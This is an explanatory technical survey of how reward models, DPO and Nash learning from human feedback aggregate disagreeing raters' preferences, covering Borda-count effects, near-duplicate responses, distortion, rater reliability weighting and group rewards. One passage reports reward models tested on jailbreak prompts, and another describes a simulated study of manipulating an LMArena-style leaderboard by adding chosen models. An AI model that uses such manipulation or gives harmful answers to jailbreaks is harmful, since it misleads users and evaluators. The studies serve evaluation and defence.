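B is a defensible choice because everyone in the example ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses with broad support over ones that a narrower majority backs and others dislike. That may be a sensible goal for a chatbot that serves millions of people with one set of behaviours. Critics say the rule can reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

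Including C also adds some relevant information, since a vote between A and B alone could not show that the 40% dislike A enough to prefer C. But this is only a rough measure of how strongly they feel, because they may find A slightly worse than C or unbearable.

Both of these populations would give the rankings in the example:

| | Value of A, B, C to the 60% | Value of A, B, C to the 40% | Average value of A | Average value of B |
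|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority feels strongly about A | 10, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Majority barely prefers A | 10, 9, 2 | 0, 9, 2 | 6 | 9 |

B is the better choice for the second population and a poor one for the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example much like the first row to show that the fit can rank B first even when A has the highest average value and a majority prefers it to each alternative. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons.

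They also describe an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for students from low-income families. The pooled comparisons therefore lower the reward for mentioning the grants. This makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money.

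In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their own number. Options above 0.8 were worth either double their number or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden factor. On average, every option was worth its own number, so the option at 1 was best. But its Borda average was about 0.55, compared with about 0.9 for an option just under 0.8, because half the time it was worth nothing and lost nearly every comparison. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda averages.

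The problem disappears when raters disagree only because of momentary errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if these errors are independent, have the same distribution for every response, and meet a mild condition, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average value. Pooling is then a sound way to reduce noise. It becomes questionable when disagreement persists and the stakes are larger for some responses than for others.

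Pooling can also combine answers to different questions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Higher reward for the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
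|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model keeps most of the accuracy on helpfulness but ranks the harmful answer higher far more often than the harmlessness model does. The two groups of raters had different instructions, so their disagreement wasn't error.

### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda average depends on the responses it is compared with. In training data, these are whatever the language model generated, often including several wordings of one answer. In the example, suppose the sample contains several versions of A that raters can't tell apart, so comparisons between them split evenly.

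| Versions of A in the sample | Wins for each version of A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

B loses to each new version of A by 60 to 40, while the existing versions of A draw with the new one. With four versions, A overtakes B. The raters' opinions are the same in every row, so the winner depends on how many times the language model rephrased A.

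Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give a formal test for this problem. Adding a near-copy of a response to the sample should barely change the rewards of the existing responses, and the copy should receive nearly the same reward as the original. They prove that the standard fit fails this test, even with a penalty on large rewards.

They solve this by weighting the comparisons. They treat every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample, and a comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. If A, B and C initially have equal shares, the four versions of A split one share between them, and B comes first again. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this weighted fit passes the test as long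 as raters' preferences change smoothly from one point to the next.

The guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. "Take these pills with alcohol" and "Don't take these pills with alcohol" share nearly all their words, so a poor measure might treat them as copies. The weighting also corrects only for duplicates. C isn't a copy of anything, so whether A or B wins still depends on whether C is in the sample.

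### Rewards that contradict every rater

When each response's score can vary freely, a fitted reward never contradicts a unanimous preference. If every rater ranks one response above another, the first beats every other response at least as often as the second does and also wins their direct comparison, so it has the higher Borda count. But real reward models compute rewards from shared features, so they can contradict a unanimous preference.

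*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved this for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. The table adapts their construction to six responses with two features, detail and warmth, measured relative to response C. The majority likes detail and cares three times as much about warmth. The minority dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. Each rater ranks the responses by how much they value them. The last column gives the best linear Bradley-Terry fit.

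| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C. The majority likes its extra warmth, and the minority likes that it has less detail. The fit still gives C′ the lower reward. The fitted weights are about 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for warmth, so the lost detail lowers the reward more than the added warmth raises it. The weights are fitted to all 15 pairs at once, and most of those pairs differ far more than C and C′ do. The weights describe an imaginary average person who likes detail a little and hardly cares about warmth, and they don't match any actual rater.

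The result also holds for other common loss functions, including the hinge loss. If we first take a majority vote on each pair, the fit returns the majority's order whenever a linear reward can produce it. But Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can still contradict a unanimous preference.

Ge and colleagues propose a different method based on the Copeland rule. It considers only orders that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that come first in at least one of these orders, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place the same way. The method passes both tests and runs in reasonable time by solving a series of small linear programs. They present their results as theory and don't claim that the method trains better chatbots. *Axiom Satisfiability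 of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a more recent algorithm that fits linear rewards to simulated and real preferences. The algorithm's rankings contradicted unanimous and majority preferences less often than those of a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

This failure is probably less serious in practice than it sounds. The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are, and in the example the two responses are almost identical. Many developers also train the features along with the weights, which gives the model more freedom to fit each pair. But Halpern and colleagues cite a later proof that the failure can still occur with richer types of reward model.

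### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far a method can fall short of the best response for the average person. In their model, each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A constant β, the same for everyone, multiplies the differences in value and sets how consistently people pick the response they prefer. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 5. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means the method could achieve only a fifth of the highest average value.

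Some loss is unavoidable because choices only partly reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose β is 10. One person in ten values response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other nine value B at 0.022 and A at 0. The first person almost always picks A, while the others pick B only 56% of the time, so the overall vote is an even split. Yet A's average value is 0.10 and B's is 0.02. If the sample contains one response like A and many like B, every pair splits evenly, so the comparisons can't identify the valuable response, and a random choice will usually miss it.

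Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person answers one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for large β. The table compares this lower bound with standard training on human feedback. Entries marked "about" or "at least" apply for large β.

| Method | No limit on changes to the language model | Model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | about β/2 | about β/2 |
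| Standard reward model, or DPO | between about β and a multiple of β² | at least exponential in β |

Without a limit on changes, the standard method picks the Borda winner, and its worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best possible. With the limit that developers normally impose, its worst case is far worse. If the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws, the loss can be unbounded even for a fixed β. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible figure in both columns by using the pairwise preferences directly instead of fitting a reward.

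Gölz and colleagues construct populations to produce these worst cases. If people value responses similarly, pooling may lose little. The measure assumes that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's and the aim is the highest average. Someone who cares more about avoiding very bad outcomes for a minority would need a different measure, and might prefer a Borda winner that nobody strongly dislikes.

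### Leaderboards of language models

Public leaderboards pool comparisons in much the same way. On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models and picks the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by their scores. The ranked items are whole systems instead of single responses, and the votes come from different people using different kinds of prompt. A programmer's vote on code and a student's vote on an essay count equally towards one score.

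Gölz and colleagues point out that such a ranking is in effect a Borda count, so their results on lost value apply to it. A model that is exceptionally good for a small group of users can rank below one that is slightly better for everyone else. A model's leaderboard position also depends on which other models are listed, just as A's position depended on C.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested whether someone could exploit this. They used a public dataset of more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models and simulated adding models chosen to help a particular competitor. In the best case, the competitor rose 15 places, from 19th to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places. The votes comparing the competitor with its original rivals didn't change.

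Which models are included can affect a ranking even without manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues found that leaving out one family of models moved some of the others by up to four places relative to each other. Part of this effect came from having fewer votes, because removing the same number of votes at random also changed the order.

They suggest stopping anyone from submitting many similar models at once, and changing the fit to give more weight to wins by models that place high in an initial ranking and less to wins by those that place low. This resembles the version of the Borda count that Nauru uses in its elections, where a first place is worth 1 point, a second place ½ and a third place ⅓.

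The reweighting cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. It therefore prevents the most extreme manipulation without making small gains harder. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating, and Fleisig and colleagues found that partial reweighting best balanced the two effects.

For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test manipulation on a live leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, and they estimate that the manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Smaller leaderboards for specialised tasks such as coding, some with about as many votes as the test data, are probably easier to influence.

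## Using rater models in training from human feedback

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can't distinguish careless answers from minority views. Developers who know which rater gave each answer can give reliable raters more weight, or fit a separate reward for each rater or group. They can also train the language model towards a mixture of responses instead of a single ranking. The right choice depends on why the raters' answers should influence the language model.

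### Why a rater's answer counts

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. If raters extend the designers' judgement, they should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. If raters provide evidence, their answers help establish a fact or show what a community believes. If raters have authority, they act as a kind of small legislature, and their answers count because of whom they represent, even when there is no correct answer.

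| Role of the raters | Example question | Who should answer | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who tend to agree with the designers | One verdict per pair |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | People with the relevant knowledge | One verdict per pair |
| Evidence about community standards | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | A representative sample | The share of raters on each side |
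| Authority | Should the chatbot take a side on a political controversy? | A random, representative sample | A fair procedure, often starting from majority rule |

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, partly because OpenAI favoured labellers who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants comes closer to evidence, because workers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and Anthropic didn't screen them for agreement.

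Coyne argues that paid raters could have authority over the company that writes their questions, because organisations can bind themselves to bodies they have created, as governments do with independent agencies. But this requires a representative group of raters and a company that agrees to be bound. Few preference datasets come from representative samples, so most developers can't claim such authority for their existing data.

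A question like "Which response is better?" covers accuracy, tone and offensiveness at once. Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately, with its own raters and its own way of combining answers. That costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each quality should count.

### Estimating each rater's errors

Weighting raters by reliability makes most sense when a question has a correct answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* weights raters with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates. In this model, each pair of responses has a hidden true preference: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely the rater is to give each answer for each true preference. The matrix can describe a rater who often calls a tie to avoid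 choosing, which Crowd-BT's single probability of agreement cannot.

The method, RGPO for short, works as follows:

1. For each pair, calculate the probability of each true preference. It is proportional to how common that preference is overall, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if it were true.
2. Update each rater's matrix, counting every answer in proportion to these probabilities. Update the overall frequencies too, and repeat both steps until the results settle.
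3. Label each pair with its most probable preference and drop the ties.
4. Train the language model with DPO or a similar method, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

Suppose the first response is better in 40% of pairs, the second is better in 40%, and the rest are ties. A careful rater is right 80% of the time, two weaker raters are each right 50% of the time, and each rater's wrong answers are split evenly between the other two options. If the careful rater picks the first response and the other two pick the second, the first is still more likely to be better, with probability 64%, compared with 32% for the second and 4% for a tie.

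A rater's reliability score is the average chance of a right answer over the three true preferences, so pure guessing scores about a third. The training weight for a pair is

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ))

H is the entropy of the vote after weighting raters by their scores. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The constant λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. If λ is 1 and five raters are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. The weight never falls below one half, so a contested pair still influences training unless the method labels it a tie.

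RGPO treats the hidden preference for each pair as a separate unknown, so it can learn about raters only from pairs that several people have judged. It also uses the same confusion matrix for easy and hard pairs. A rater who happens to receive many hard pairs will disagree with others more often and can look less reliable as a result, even though the researchers argue that the scores take difficulty into account.

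### Where plain pooling did as well

The researchers tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They trained two open-weight models using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SimPO. The plain versions of these methods weighted all raters equally. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of an early GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

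| Training | Llama-3-8B, plain | Llama-3-8B, RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B, plain | Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.9% | – | 74.4% | – |
| DPO on MultiPref | 43.7% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| IPO on MultiPref | 51.9% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| SimPO on MultiPref | 36.1% | 37.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| IPO on HelpSteer2 | 40.0% | 41.8% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
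| SimPO on HelpSteer2 | 6.1% | 26.1% | 56.7% | 64.9% |

Plain pooling did slightly better than RGPO for Qwen with DPO and IPO on MultiPref. RGPO scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons when two measures from another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, are included. Only 15 of these gains were statistically significant, and ten of those were with SimPO. Plain SimPO on HelpSteer2 had left both models much worse than before, and RGPO recovered only part of the loss on Arena-Hard.

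Some of the benefit may come from dropping contested pairs rather than from estimating raters' reliability. RGPO labelled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties and discarded them, compared with 12% when every rater's vote counted equally. Training with plain DPO without the pairs that raters felt least sure about raised Llama's score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain. Still, the reliability estimates seem to matter. On AlpacaEval 2's length-adjusted measure, full RGPO scored 38.3%, compared with 35.8% for a version without the estimates and 35.6% for plain DPO.

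### Weighting raters who have authority

These benchmarks reward answers that beat GPT-4's. They don't measure whether raters in the minority got a model they would prefer, which matters if the raters are meant to represent people.

RGPO treats the hidden preference as a statistical summary that need not be the one correct answer. But the method still lowers its estimate of a rater's reliability when that rater consistently disagrees with the others. If two camps hold firm opposite views, the larger camp will tend to look accurate and the smaller one mistaken, much as Crowd-BT inverted the minority's votes in the dessert example. Coyne argues that it makes little sense to treat raters as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing. The same objection applies to giving them less weight for disagreeing.

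Under authority, a developer therefore needs a reason for weighting raters unequally that doesn't depend on what opinions they hold. The developer can give less weight to raters who fail questions with undisputed answers or who answer repeated questions at random. The developer can also use weights to correct an unrepresentative sample. If a group makes up 40% of the population but only 20% of the raters, each member's answer should get a weight of 2, and everyone else's a weight of 0.75.

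Reliability weighting also causes problems when raters provide evidence about community standards. If 30% of people find a joke offensive, the developer wants to learn that figure, and weighting raters by agreement would push it towards zero. When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, weighting is fine, but the developer should measure reliability against the designers' own answers, because raters can agree closely with each other and still misunderstand what the designers want.

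### A sharpness or a reward for each rater

Liu and colleagues describe reward models that give each rater a constant β for how sharply they respond to differences in reward, like the scale in the earlier rater models. Some versions let β vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

With a positive β, all raters still have the same order of preference. A personal reward drops this restriction:

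P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(vᵀΘ(φ₁ − φ₂)))

The vector v describes the rater, φ₁ and φ₂ contain the features of the two responses, and the matrix Θ links v to those features. Suppose the first response has one more unit of detail than the second, and the second has half a unit more warmth. A rater who values detail at 2 and is indifferent to warmth picks the first response 88% of the time. A rater who values detail at −1 and warmth at 1 picks it 18% of the time. Two raters who shared the same reward and differed only in a positive β could not produce both figures.

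The difficulty is the number of unknowns. If a response has 4,096 features, separate rewards for MultiPref's 227 raters would need about 930,000 weights. If 20 numbers describe each rater, Θ has 81,920 entries. Requiring Θ to have rank 2, so that raters differ along only two shared dimensions of taste, reduces the number of unknowns to about 8,200. Halpern and colleagues explain that such methods can then estimate a new user's preferences from a few comparisons.

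Personal rewards suit questions of taste, such as tone and length, where the chatbot can give each user a different answer. They are a poor fit for facts, because a wrong dosage is unsafe even if the user prefers it. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Personalisation also can't settle what a chatbot should do when the same policy has to apply to everyone.

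The personal constants can also guide data collection, because a comparison from a sharper rater gives more information about the common reward. Sending more comparisons to sharper raters is efficient for factual questions, but on questions where raters have authority, it would give some people more say than others.

### Rewards for groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) assume that raters belong to a few hidden groups and fit one reward per group, rather than one for all raters or one for each rater. They fit these rewards by expectation-maximisation, the two-step procedure used for mixtures of rankings.

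They also prove a limit on how well a single reward can match each group's preferences. A single reward fits the pooled win rate, which is the average of the groups' win rates weighted by group size. The distance between this reward and a group's ideal reward is at least proportional to (1 − η) × ε, where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. For equally distinctive groups, the bound is 1.8 times as large for a group of 10% as for a group of 50%.

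In an experiment with movie reviews, the majority wanted positive text and cared little about length, while the minority wanted concise text and cared little about how positive it was. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on a single reward and wrote text that was very positive but not concise. Text that was both positive and concise would have satisfied both groups.

After fitting the group rewards, the developer has to combine them. Averaging them, weighted by group size, favours the highest total benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues instead look for the language model that does best for its worst-off group:

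maximise the smallest value, over all groups, of (the group's average reward − the penalty for leaving the starting model)

They report that this method outperformed existing ones with both GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. *MPO* (2025) relates the two approaches by showing that the worst-off objective is a weighted average whose weights are always the least favourable for the current model.

Suppose 60% of people value response A at 10 and B at 3, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 3. The average favours A, by 6 to 3. The worst-off rule favours B, because A leaves the second group with nothing, and it would still favour B if that group were only 1% of people. This may be right if A seriously harms the small group. But the rule also gives a veto to any cluster the fitting procedure finds, including a few raters who misread the instructions. On factual questions, it would give a veto to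 any group with a mistaken belief.

The worst-off rule also has a technical weakness, which is that its result depends on where each group's zero point is set. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to both of the second group's values explains its choices equally well. The group then values A at 5 and B at 8, and the rule selects an even mixture, which gives both groups 6.5. The developer has to choose a common zero point, for instance by measuring every group's reward relative to the starting model. Maximizing the average avoids this problem, but its result still depends on the units of each group's rewards. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the unit comes from how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much they care.

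Both rules need to link answers to the people who gave them, because anonymous comparisons can't determine the average reward over users, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves. According to Halpern and colleagues, with enough raters, two comparisons from each can be enough to identify the distribution of tastes in some linear models.

A developer can also keep the groups of raters separate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that infer each rater's type and train a language model for each type. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use a set of models like this: showing users several answers, writing a consensus statement, letting each user choose a model, or picking one at random each time.

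### A mixture when majorities run in a circle

Majority preferences can be circular even when each rater's preferences are consistent. Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses ABC, 35% rank them BCA and 25% rank them CAB. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

A pooled reward cannot reproduce a preference cycle, so it must contradict at least one of the majority preferences. B has the highest Borda average, so a strongly optimised language model would nearly always give B, although 65% of raters prefer A to B. Raheja and Pochhi call this narrowing to one response "preference collapse".

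A maximal lottery instead chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no other response or mixture beats it on average. When three responses beat each other in a circle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margins are 30 points for A over B, 50 for B over C and 20 for C over A, so the lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Each response wins exactly half the time against this mixture.

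Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this idea into a training method. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. They then look for

π* = the π that maximises its lowest win rate against any other π′

Here π and π′ are ways of choosing responses. This is a game between two players with the same options, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

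The language model and a rival version of it each write a response. The model's reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that its response wins. In the main algorithm, Nash-MD, the rival is a blend of the current model and the starting model. Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that plain self-play may be unstable and added a correction that keeps successive versions of the model closer together.

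Munos and colleagues argue that mixtures reflect diverse preferences better and change more smoothly. In their example, three groups each care about a different pair of responses, and the majority preferences form a cycle. With group shares of 30%, 35% and 35%, the equilibrium gives the responses probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A reward model ranks the first response highest, but switches to the second if the first group grows to slightly more than a third. A preference model also depends less on which responses were in the training sample, since it compares each pair directly.

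But a maximal lottery doesn't represent people's preferences proportionally. It always picks a majority winner when there is one, so if 51% of people prefer one response to every other, the preferences of the remaining 49% have no effect. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of a response don't affect the lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. Randomising also makes little sense for factual questions, where the developer should want the answer most likely to be correct.

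### How Nash learning and DPO respond to new answers

Holliday and colleagues compared Nash learning and DPO with the standard Borda lottery on several basic properties. They studied only how the methods combine preferences, not how training on one response affects other responses.

| Property | Borda lottery | DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a response up in one rater's ranking never makes it less likely | Yes | Yes | Only with a strong enough penalty |
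| Adding a rater who ranks a response first never makes it less likely | Yes | No | No |
| Training on two batches gives the same result in either order | Yes | Yes | No |

The first property holds for Nash learning on full rankings only if τ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is at least 1/8. Other kinds of preference data can require a τ of at least 3/8. Munos and colleagues used a τ of 0.008 for their reported results.

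Holliday and colleagues found violations in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 raters judged four responses to each of 1,399 prompts. In one case, Nash learning lowered a response's probability from 59% to 45% after a rater moved that response up. In another, adding a rater who ranked a response first made DPO lower that response's probability from 87% to 27%. When the raters for one prompt were split into two batches, the order of the batches determined which of two responses Nash learning chose almost every time.

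The first kind of violation was fairly rare. With τ at 0.01, it affected about 5% of the prompts where a single rater could noticeably change the result, and it disappeared at 0.1. Batch order affected the result more often, in 18% to 21% of all prompts with τ at 0.01, which matters because developers often train in stages. The dramatic examples depend on starting models that give almost all their probability to one of the four responses, but Holliday and colleagues also found violations with more even starting models.

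They don't conclude that developers should reject either method. They show that a modified version of IPO reproduces the Borda lottery and so has all three properties, but a developer who uses it has to accept the Borda count's weaknesses.

### Limits in practice

HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each annotation, so the RGPO paper treats each of the six positions in the dataset's annotation lists as one rater. Use of the rating scale did differ between positions, and their reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. But if several people filled the same position, its score describes a mixture of them. Nash learning avoids this problem because it needs only anonymous pairwise comparisons. So does a method that Halpern and colleagues describe, which fits a small set of weighted reward functions to the observed split on each pair. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reward functions that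 score A higher should have 60% of the total weight. These reward functions can represent disagreement without showing which raters hold which view.

Knowing who gave each answer doesn't help much if each person gives few answers. On MultiPref, the average reliability score was 0.65, but some raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had judged very few pairs. A prior that pulls such scores towards the average would prevent the method from treating raters with few answers as if they were guessing.

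A model also has to generalise beyond its data to new responses, prompts and people, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Rater models add further assumptions at each step. A reliability score based on cooking questions may not hold for legal ones, and raters who split into two groups over politeness may split differently over politics. A worst-off objective protects only groups represented among the raters, and only on the kinds of prompts used in training. Developers should test a rater model on held-out prompts and raters before relying on it.

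Keeping each person's answers together also creates a privacy risk. Someone's choices on political, medical or religious prompts can reveal their views even if a random number replaces their name, and a personal reward vector summarises the same information. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical guarantees for private versions of DPO. A developer who needs only reliability weights can calculate them internally and release the weighted pairs without identifiers, but outside researchers then can't check whether the weights suppress a particular group's views.
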